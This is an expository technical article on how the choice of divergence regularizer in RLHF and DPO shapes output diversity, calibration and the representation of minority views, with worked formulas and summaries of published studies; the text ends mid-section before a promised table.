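# How the choice of divergence regularizer affects diversity, calibration and minority views in preference-tuned language models

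## What does the regularizer do in preference training?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes an answer by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference training shifts the probabilities towards answers people like. It became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT. It usually combines a reward for answers people prefer with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before preference training.

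That penalty is the regularizer. It can use any of many measures of how far one distribution has moved from another. The standard choice is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a bad reputation. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) linked it to repetitive output and a narrow range of political views in trained models, and proposed replacements.

### The pipeline and the penalised reward

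A lot of later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. The team began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue internet text. For supervised fine-tuning, about 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team split every ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer. They used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a single score to an answer to a given prompt. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raised the probability of answers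 that scored well.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The reference model is a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model.

Going from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

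A wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

The assumption also puts all labelers on one scale. Suppose 60 labelers in 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and it would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), lists among the model's known failures that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify distinct types of annotator. Another is that real preferences are sometimes circular, which no set of scores can reproduce.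 Disagreement is common. In the OpenAI project, the labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

With a reward model in hand, the training objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy || reference),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy itself generates, and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. A small β means a weak penalty. In code, the penalty is simpler than it looks. At each token the program takes the log-probability under the policy, subtracts the log-probability under the reference model and multiplies by β. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this charge falls on every token, while the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer.

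Preference training includes a penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, trained only on answers like those the reference model writes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested what happens when a policy moves away from such answers. They trained summarisation policies at a range of β values and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation helped, but with more of it, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgment.

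Stiennon and colleagues gave a second purpose for the penalty: it deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however slim that answer's lead. So the reverse KL penalty, which is often blamed for the loss of diversity, was included partly to prevent that loss. Whether a different divergence would prevent it better is still an open question.

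In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also relied on the penalty to keep generated text coherent and on topic. They asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation, for instance how positive it was. Policies that moved further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

They also found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, a problem that affects every comparison of regularizers. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the KL divergence exceeded a chosen value and lowering it when the divergence fell below that value.

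Researchers disagree more about the penalty outside preference training. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, *Magistral* (2025) found that a KL penalty mainly hindered the training of a reasoning model, because the model was expected to end up far from where it started. *ReToolSQL* (2026), however, which trained a model to write database queries, found that a small penalty early in the run kept the model exploring and improved its accuracy. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy (a measure of spread, defined below) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 training steps. In RLHF itself, a KL penalty towards a reference model is still the most popular regularizer, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

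### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and noticed that its exact solution has a closed form. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward of an answer through the policy itself: β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss computed directly on preference pairs, with π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model, y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one:

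loss = −log σ( β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The regularizer still acts through β and the ratios. If a policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer the winner at β = 1, but only 53% at β = 0.1. If labelers in fact prefer the winner far more often than 53% of the time, training at β = 0.1 will keep raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

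DPO differs from the reinforcement learning version in two ways that matter later. First, it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, and its loss has no term for answers outside them. Second, it is equivalent to the penalised objective only at the exact solution. Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing enforces the KL constraint before training reaches that solution, and they offer this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

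### The two directions of KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same answers, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average runs over P. Reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), averages over answers the policy gives. Forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over answers the reference model gives. A prompt with just two possible answers, A and B, is enough to show how much this matters (values in natural-log units):

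| Reference model (A / B) | Policy (A / B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 99.99% / 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.99% / 0.01% | 50% / 50% | 3.91 | 0.69 |

In the top two rows, the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time. When the policy's probability for that answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, reverse KL barely changes, and it can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) here. Forward KL more than doubles and has no upper limit. In the bottom two rows, the policy starts giving an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Reverse KL is then the one that more than doubles and has no upper limit, while forward KL barely changes.

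The top rows are examples of a general result. Suppose a policy deletes an answer that has probability m under the reference model and scales up all the others in proportion. Each remaining answer then has a probability ratio of 1/(1 − m) to the reference, so the reverse KL is −ln(1 − m). For a 10% answer, this is 0.105. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.01 in units of reward, so deleting the answer improves the objective if it raises average reward by slightly more than that. The forward KL of the same deletion is infinite.

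This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and it explains much of the suspicion of reverse KL. But the calculation compares only two policies, one that keeps the answer as it was and one that removes it entirely. A policy can also keep an answer at reduced probability, and what happens then depends on how the penalty changes as the probability falls.

Papers differ on which direction of KL they call forward and which they call reverse. Here reverse KL always means KL(policy || reference), which averages over the policy's own answers. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the names the same way, as does Lambert for the penalty. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls KL(policy || reference) "forward KL", and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call KL(reference || policy) "reverse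 KL".

A more fundamental confusion is between the regularizer and the fitting divergence. The regularizer measures the policy's distance from the reference model, while the fitting divergence measures its distance from a target distribution, the ideal policy that would maximise the objective exactly. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) also uses the terms forward and reverse KL, but for the fitting divergence. Standard RLHF uses reverse KL for both, so an argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about the other.

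A regularizer's code may not optimize the divergence it is named after. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes a penalty whose designers meant it to estimate KL(policy || reference). The penalty's average value equals that divergence when the samples come from the current policy. But the model is updated using the penalty's gradient, and Vojnovic and Yun found that, for a policy that training no longer changes, this is the gradient of KL(reference || policy). They could not tell whether the designers had intended this.

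### The wider family of f-divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family. Write u for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), so that u = 1 means the policy has left an answer's probability unchanged. Choose any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's answers:

D_f(policy, reference) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The table below includes the derivative f′, which measures how fast the penalty rises as the policy adds probability to an answer whose ratio is already u. The formulas are from Wang and colleagues. The two right-hand columns show f′(u) − f′(1), so the value for an unchanged answer is zero. They use u = 0.01, where the policy gives an answer a hundredth of its former probability, and u = 100. The alpha row uses α = 0.5. A negative value means that restoring probability to the answer lowers the penalty.

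| Regularizer | f(u) | f′(u) | Price at u = 0.01 | Price at u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −99 | 0.99 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −3.9 | 0.68 |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −18 | 1.8 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2.0 | 198 |

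Forward KL pulls very hard on neglected answers and hardly at all on inflated ones. Chi-squared does the reverse, penalizing inflation heavily and neglect only lightly. The alpha family interpolates between the two KLs, approaching reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. Jensen-Shannon measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. Its pull on neglected answers is slightly weaker than that of reverse KL, so it is not a compromise between the two KLs there, although it is often presented as one. It differs from reverse KL mainly in how lightly it penalizes inflation.

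As u approaches 0, f′(u) falls to minus infinity under the first four regularizers, but only to −2 under chi-squared. Wang and colleagues extend DPO by replacing the logarithm in the loss with f′, and their derivation requires that the best policy never give an answer exactly zero probability. An f′ that falls to minus infinity guarantees this, so the derivation covers the first four regularizers but not chi-squared.

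Close to u = 1, all five penalties have the same shape and differ only in scale. As tabulated, Jensen-Shannon is half as strong as either KL there, and chi-squared is twice as strong. The tabulated Jensen-Shannon generator is double the textbook divergence, so an implementation that uses the textbook version is weaker still. An experiment that swaps the divergence and holds β fixed therefore changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape. For this reason, and because Ziegler and colleagues observed drift between random seeds, a difference in diversity at equal β is weak evidence about the divergence itself.

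### Three things a model can lose

Complaints about preference-tuned models tend to run together losses that need separate measurements.

Diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt vary. The basic measure is entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and log n when it picks evenly among n answers. Researchers calculate it over single tokens, whole responses or final answers, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* cautions that these are different quantities. Other measures use sampled text. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with the others, so a higher value means less diversity. Where answers can be checked, researchers often report the chance that at least one of k samples is correct (pass@k), which credits variety only when it produces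 a correct answer.

A model is factually calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better on both measures.

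Distributional calibration is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of a population. If 30% of people in a survey choose an option, a model standing in for that population should choose it in about 30% of samples. Total variation distance is a simple measure of the mismatch. It is half the sum, over all options, of the absolute difference between the model's share and the population's.

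An example adapted from Rafailov and colleagues shows how far these can come apart. They imagined a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the belief, they argued, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Take many statements of that kind, all false, and ask three models whether each is true:

| Model | Entropy | ECE | Brier score | Distance from population |
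|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "false" 99% of the time | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| Answers "true" and "false" equally often | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answers "true" 99% of the time | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Confidence here is the probability the model gives to its answer. Most users would want the first model, but it has almost no diversity and gives almost no weight to the views of half the population. The second matches the population exactly and has a perfect ECE, since it is 50% confident and right 50% of the time. Yet it is useless as a source of facts, and only the Brier score shows this. The third is as concentrated as the first but wrong nearly every time, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a well-informed model from a badly overconfident one.

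A model that rejects the misconception in a hundred different phrasings will do well on distinct-n and self-BLEU, which measure variety of wording, while expressing a single view. More varied answers also don't always represent a population better. If a population splits 80 to 20 on a question of opinion, a model that answers 50–50 has higher entropy than the population but misstates each side's share by 30 points.

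## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

A regularizer can only account for diversity lost during preference training, so the timing of the loss matters as well as its size. Preference training comes after pretraining, which produces the base model, and supervised fine-tuning, which produces the reference model. If supervised fine-tuning has removed an answer, a penalty for diverging from the reference model gives the policy no reason to bring it back.

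### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained the result further with PPO and a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model and measured diversity in three ways. The first measure was distinct-n, the word-sequence count, corrected for length. The second was the average distance between the summaries' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The third used a classifier to judge whether sentences from two summaries contradict or imply each other.

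The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the supervised model's when compared by word sequences and embeddings, but the classifier showed no meaningful difference. The team also trained models from the older OPT family in five sizes, and the gap in those was very large. At 6.7 billion parameters, embedding diversity was 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after RLHF. The word-sequence score fell from 0.79 to 0.07, so the 16 summaries were nearly copies of one another.

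Variety across posts fell much less. With one summary from each of many posts, both 6.7-billion-parameter OPT models had an embedding diversity of 0.73. The LLaMA models showed a small gap on this test, which Kirk and colleagues took as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. The reward model alone didn't explain that gap, because variety across posts stayed about as high as before when they used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model.

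RLHF did improve the quality of the summaries. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them higher than the supervised ones, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike the training data. Among models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected this was because their metrics suit short outputs.

Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation policies with the penalty weight β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that heavier penalties gave *less* diversity and generally worse summaries. The objective implies that a heavier penalty should preserve more diversity, because its exact optimum moves towards the reference model as β grows, and the reference model was more diverse than the trained policy. They offered no theoretical explanation. The result suggests that some of the runs ended well short of the optimum, in which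 case the optimum is a poor guide to what PPO produces.

### Following the loss from the base model

Kirk and colleagues measured everything against the supervised model, so their figures leave out whatever supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started one step earlier. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training, and compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. The rest belonged to three lineages:

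- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- **Instruct** started from the supervised Think checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million further examples, drawn from more sources and without reasoning traces. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
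- **RL-Zero**, a group of six models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning stage in Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, so DPO was the only stage that used the standard regularizer.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers. They used measures much like Kirk and colleagues' and added the Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

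| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Average embedding diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, but variety of wording did not fall. On story prompts, Think's word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, so researchers using only distinct-n could have reported a gain in diversity.

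Nearly all of Think's diversity loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the regularizer was applied. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(training data || model), which is mass-covering because it averages over the training data. The largest diversity loss in the table therefore came from applying a mass-covering objective to narrow data.

The Instruct figures are harder to interpret because the model's supervised stage began from the already narrowed Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The −38 therefore combines a large loss with a partial recovery. DPO then removed 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO removes the most diversity where the most remains, and that it had little effect in Think because the preferred and rejected answers were already similar. On three mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly raised Think's diversity.

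They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on the six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity hardly changed.

This is the best stage-by-stage account available, though it covers one model family at one size. Think and Instruct also differ in more than their data, since one started where the other's supervised training ended, so Karouzos and colleagues say that the location of the loss "co-varies" with data composition. The result also depends on which kind of diversity is measured. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised and reward-based steps affected variety in next-token predictions differently from variety in whole outputs.

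### Sameness within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries that people had put to chatbots, chose 100 and had more than 70 finished models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

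Those similarity scores need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave 0.1 to 0.2 as the similarity of randomly paired answers, but such pairs mostly answer different queries, and they call the figure only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. They paired answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The share for all same-prompt pairs was 61%, two to three times as high, so some convergence remains after the correction. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the original responses about time, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a matched set of human answers for comparison.

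Even taken at face value, the Hivemind results provide little evidence about regularizers, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare training stages. Similarity between different companies' models doesn't rule out the regularizer as a cause. If base models trained on similar text have the same most likely answer, anything that shifts more probability onto that answer will make the models agree more often.

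### Data, templates and a taste for the familiar

Several causes besides the regularizer could produce the same effects. Narrow fine-tuning data is the obvious candidate after the Olmo results, but supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the distribution they should match, and that fine-tuning can move models closer to it whether they start out too varied or not varied enough. The recovery in Instruct is consistent with this. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to avoid training on data from only one or two teacher models.

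The chat template, which wraps each request in markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, may also reduce diversity. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on the same requests with and without the template, leaving the weights unchanged. Diversity was lower with the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding diversity on one story-completion task was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the markers with meaningless substitutes helped only modestly, and even plain-text labels for the two speakers kept diversity down. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and it showed the effect on eight of the nine tasks. Comparing a base model given plain text with a chat model given its template therefore mixes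 the effect of training with the effect of the template.

A third explanation puts the problem in the preference labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the reward is

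r(y) = r_true(y) + w · log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real merit and w is the weight of familiarity. They estimated w at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the reverse KL objective gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The exponent reduces diversity by exaggerating the reference model's preferences. Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Without the bias, the best policy keeps that split. The split becomes 69–31 when w equals β, and 92–8 when w is five times β. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

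The derivation is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated w from per-token probabilities and helpfulness ratings, so their values can't simply be combined with a typical β in a formula for whole answers. The formula also assumes that the base model and the reference model are the same, whereas developers usually penalise distance from the supervised model. Still, the mechanism is a serious alternative to the regularizer as an explanation for lost diversity. The familiar answer earns a higher reward whatever the penalty, and a different divergence would change only how strongly that advantage affects the probabilities.

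Zhang and colleagues also proposed asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities, which needs no training. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times that of ordinary prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The gain may not come from asking for probabilities, since in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

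A model can evidently describe variety that it doesn't produce when sampled one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. The paper attributes this failure to instruction-targeted training after pretraining.

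These results cast some doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at inference time alone cannot address the loss of diversity. They tested one such change, removing reasoning, but other prompts do help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor request in five ways. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

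### Diversity among good answers

All of these measures count any variety, including variety among mistakes, so a base model that writes ten broken programs in ten different ways looks diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only variety among outputs of sufficient quality.

The study used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input format but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. A language model judged the quality and similarity of stories generated from 100 prompts. The tested models came from the Llama and Tulu families, which include base,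 supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning versions.

The table compares the diversity of preference-tuned models with that of supervised ones. Each figure is an effect size, which is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Positive figures mean the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

| What the measure counts | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Variety regardless of quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
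| Variety weighted by quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety among valid outputs only | −1.31 | not measured |

The comparison reverses twice because each row measures something different. Suppose a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work, and 8 of the working programs do different things. A preference-tuned model writes 28 that work, of which 14 do different things. Preference tuning has made the model more useful to someone who wants many different working programs, since it produces 14 instead of 8. But it has also narrowed the model, because only half of its working programs are distinct, compared with 80% for the supervised model.

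For programs, the gain came mostly from reinforcement learning. DPO alone showed a smaller advantage over supervised fine-tuning, 0.39, which was not statistically significant.

Karouzos and colleagues applied a similar test to the six Olmo tasks with checkable answers, measuring how much of the diversity loss remained among correct outputs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another. The rest of the loss came from the disappearance of wrong answers, which few users would mind losing.

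Narrowing among correct answers has a drawback too, since it makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. But Think was right 93% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so the base model remained less accurate even with 16 answers. Karouzos and colleagues consider the narrowing most harmful on stories and contested values, where there are no wrong answers of this kind to remove.

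### How much could a different divergence recover?

In the Olmo models, DPO accounts for a loss of 4 points in Think, equal to about 6% of its net loss of 62, and 23 points in Instruct, about 35% of its loss of 66. These figures are better read as upper limits on what a different divergence in DPO could save than as estimates, because the DPO stage also introduced new preference data, whose labels may have favored familiar responses. Some of the diversity it removed was also probably error.

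In older pipelines, the regularizer can affect a larger share of the diversity. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, RLHF removed 87% of the embedding diversity that remained after supervised fine-tuning. By the same calculation, DPO removed 37% of the remaining diversity in Instruct and about 11% in Think. The comparison is rough because the OPT figure comes from short summaries and a different sampling temperature, but it shows that the share the regularizer can affect varies a great deal between pipelines.

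Karouzos and colleagues are more hopeful about changing the objective. Think and Instruct reached nearly the same final diversity by different routes, and they infer that better data can slow the loss but may not raise the final level. To raise it, they suggest forward KL, an entropy constraint or no KL penalty, and they point to RL-Zero, which had no penalty and kept 93% of its diversity. RL-Zero is weak evidence for this because it skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO altogether, and its variants solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, against 80% for Instruct. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage also had no KL penalty, yet it lost another 5 points of diversity there.

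Changing the divergence used in DPO does not change the reference model, which has already lost diversity by that stage. With a regularizer strong enough to stop DPO from changing the policy at all, Think would have kept 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct 62%, but neither would have learned anything from the preference data.

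## What policy does each divergence ask for?

For each prompt, the reward, reference model, divergence and value of β together determine one best policy, called the target distribution. A perfect optimiser would reach it, but actual training can miss it, as Kirk and colleagues' summarisation runs apparently did. Calculating the target distribution for each divergence allows a comparison without the noise of training runs.

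### Solving for the target distribution

For a fixed prompt, let r(y) be the reward of answer y. The best policy maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

using probabilities that add up to 1 and are never negative. The usual method is a Lagrange multiplier: subtract λ(Σ π(y) − 1) from the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. The reference probability cancels out of the penalty's derivative, which leaves

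r(y) − β · f′(u) = λ, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y).

Since λ is the same number for every answer, reward minus β times the price f′(u) must be equal across all the answers the policy gives. If it were higher for A than for B, moving a little probability from B to A would improve the objective. Because f is convex, f′ rises with u and (for the five regularizers here) has an inverse, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

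where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. When f′(0) is finite, this equation has no positive solution for an answer with a low enough reward, and the best policy gives that answer a probability of exactly zero.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the general formula for divergences that never produce such zeros. They note that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because λ absorbs it. This matters because Bradley-Terry leaves that constant undetermined. Wang and colleagues print one version of the formula with a normalising constant in front of the inverse function instead of λ inside it, which is correct only for reverse KL. The proof in their appendix uses λ.

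Inverting each f′ gives five quite different curves:

| Regularizer | Target probability of answer y |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z |
| Forward KL | π_ref(y) · β / (Λ − r(y)) |
| Jensen-Shannon | π_ref(y) · w/(2 − w), with w = exp((r(y) − λ)/β) |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | π_ref(y) · (1 − α(r(y) − λ)/β)^(−1/α) |
| Chi-squared | π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2β)) |

Under reverse KL, probability grows exponentially with reward, and the normalizing constant is Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) derives this case from the general formula. Under chi-squared, probability rises linearly with reward and is zero below a threshold.

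The forward KL formula describes a hyperbola. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that Λ must be larger than the highest reward and that exactly one value works. That value has no general formula and must be found numerically, which is why *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls the solution implicit.

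### Two answers, one preferred four times in five

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference model gives equally often, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A's reward is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1 the two prices must differ by

f′(u_A) − f′(u_B) = 1.39/0.1 ≈ 13.9.

Since A started at 50%, its probability can at most double, so u_A cannot exceed 2. For all five divergences, f′ rises little between 1 and 2, so nearly all of the difference between f′(u_A) and f′(u_B) has to come from a very low f′(u_B). How rare B becomes depends on how fast f′ falls as u approaches zero.

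Under reverse KL, f′ falls slowly, like log u. It drops by only 2.3 each time B becomes ten times rarer, so B has to become extremely rare before f′ reaches the required level. The odds in favor of A are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and B's share is 0.0001%.

Forward KL has f′ = −1/u, which falls much faster as u shrinks. f′(u_B) is low enough to offset B's lower reward once u_B is about 0.07, which leaves B with 3.5% of the answers. For the alpha divergence with α = 0.5, f′ falls like −2/√u, which leaves B with 0.9%.

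Jensen-Shannon behaves like reverse KL near zero, since its f′ also falls logarithmically, but its f′ for A hardly rises as A's share grows. B ends up with about 0.00003%, a third of its share under reverse KL. Chi-squared removes B entirely. Its f′ rises from −2 at u = 0 to 2 at u = 2, so the values for A and B can differ by at most 4, and any reward gap above 4β eliminates the worse answer.

The same numbers apply to DPO when the data consists of many comparisons of A with B and the policy gives no other answers. For the first four regularizers, the loss in Wang and colleagues' version of DPO is lowest when β times the difference between the marginal penalties on A and B equals ln 4.

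*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) classifies divergences in a similar way, by how the second derivative f″ behaves as u approaches zero and infinity. Changing the behavior near zero changes which answers can disappear. For example, Wu and colleagues list a mixed penalty that adds reverse KL to chi-squared. The logarithm from reverse KL restores the infinite drop at zero, and B keeps 0.005%, more than under either divergence alone.

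Giving every answer some probability does little to protect diversity, because that probability can be as small as one in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the reverse KL optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a few answers. But the proof still allows a policy that almost always gives the same few answers.

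### Equal β is not equal strength

The ranking in the example holds only at that value of β. The table gives B's share of the answers at four values, with everything else unchanged:

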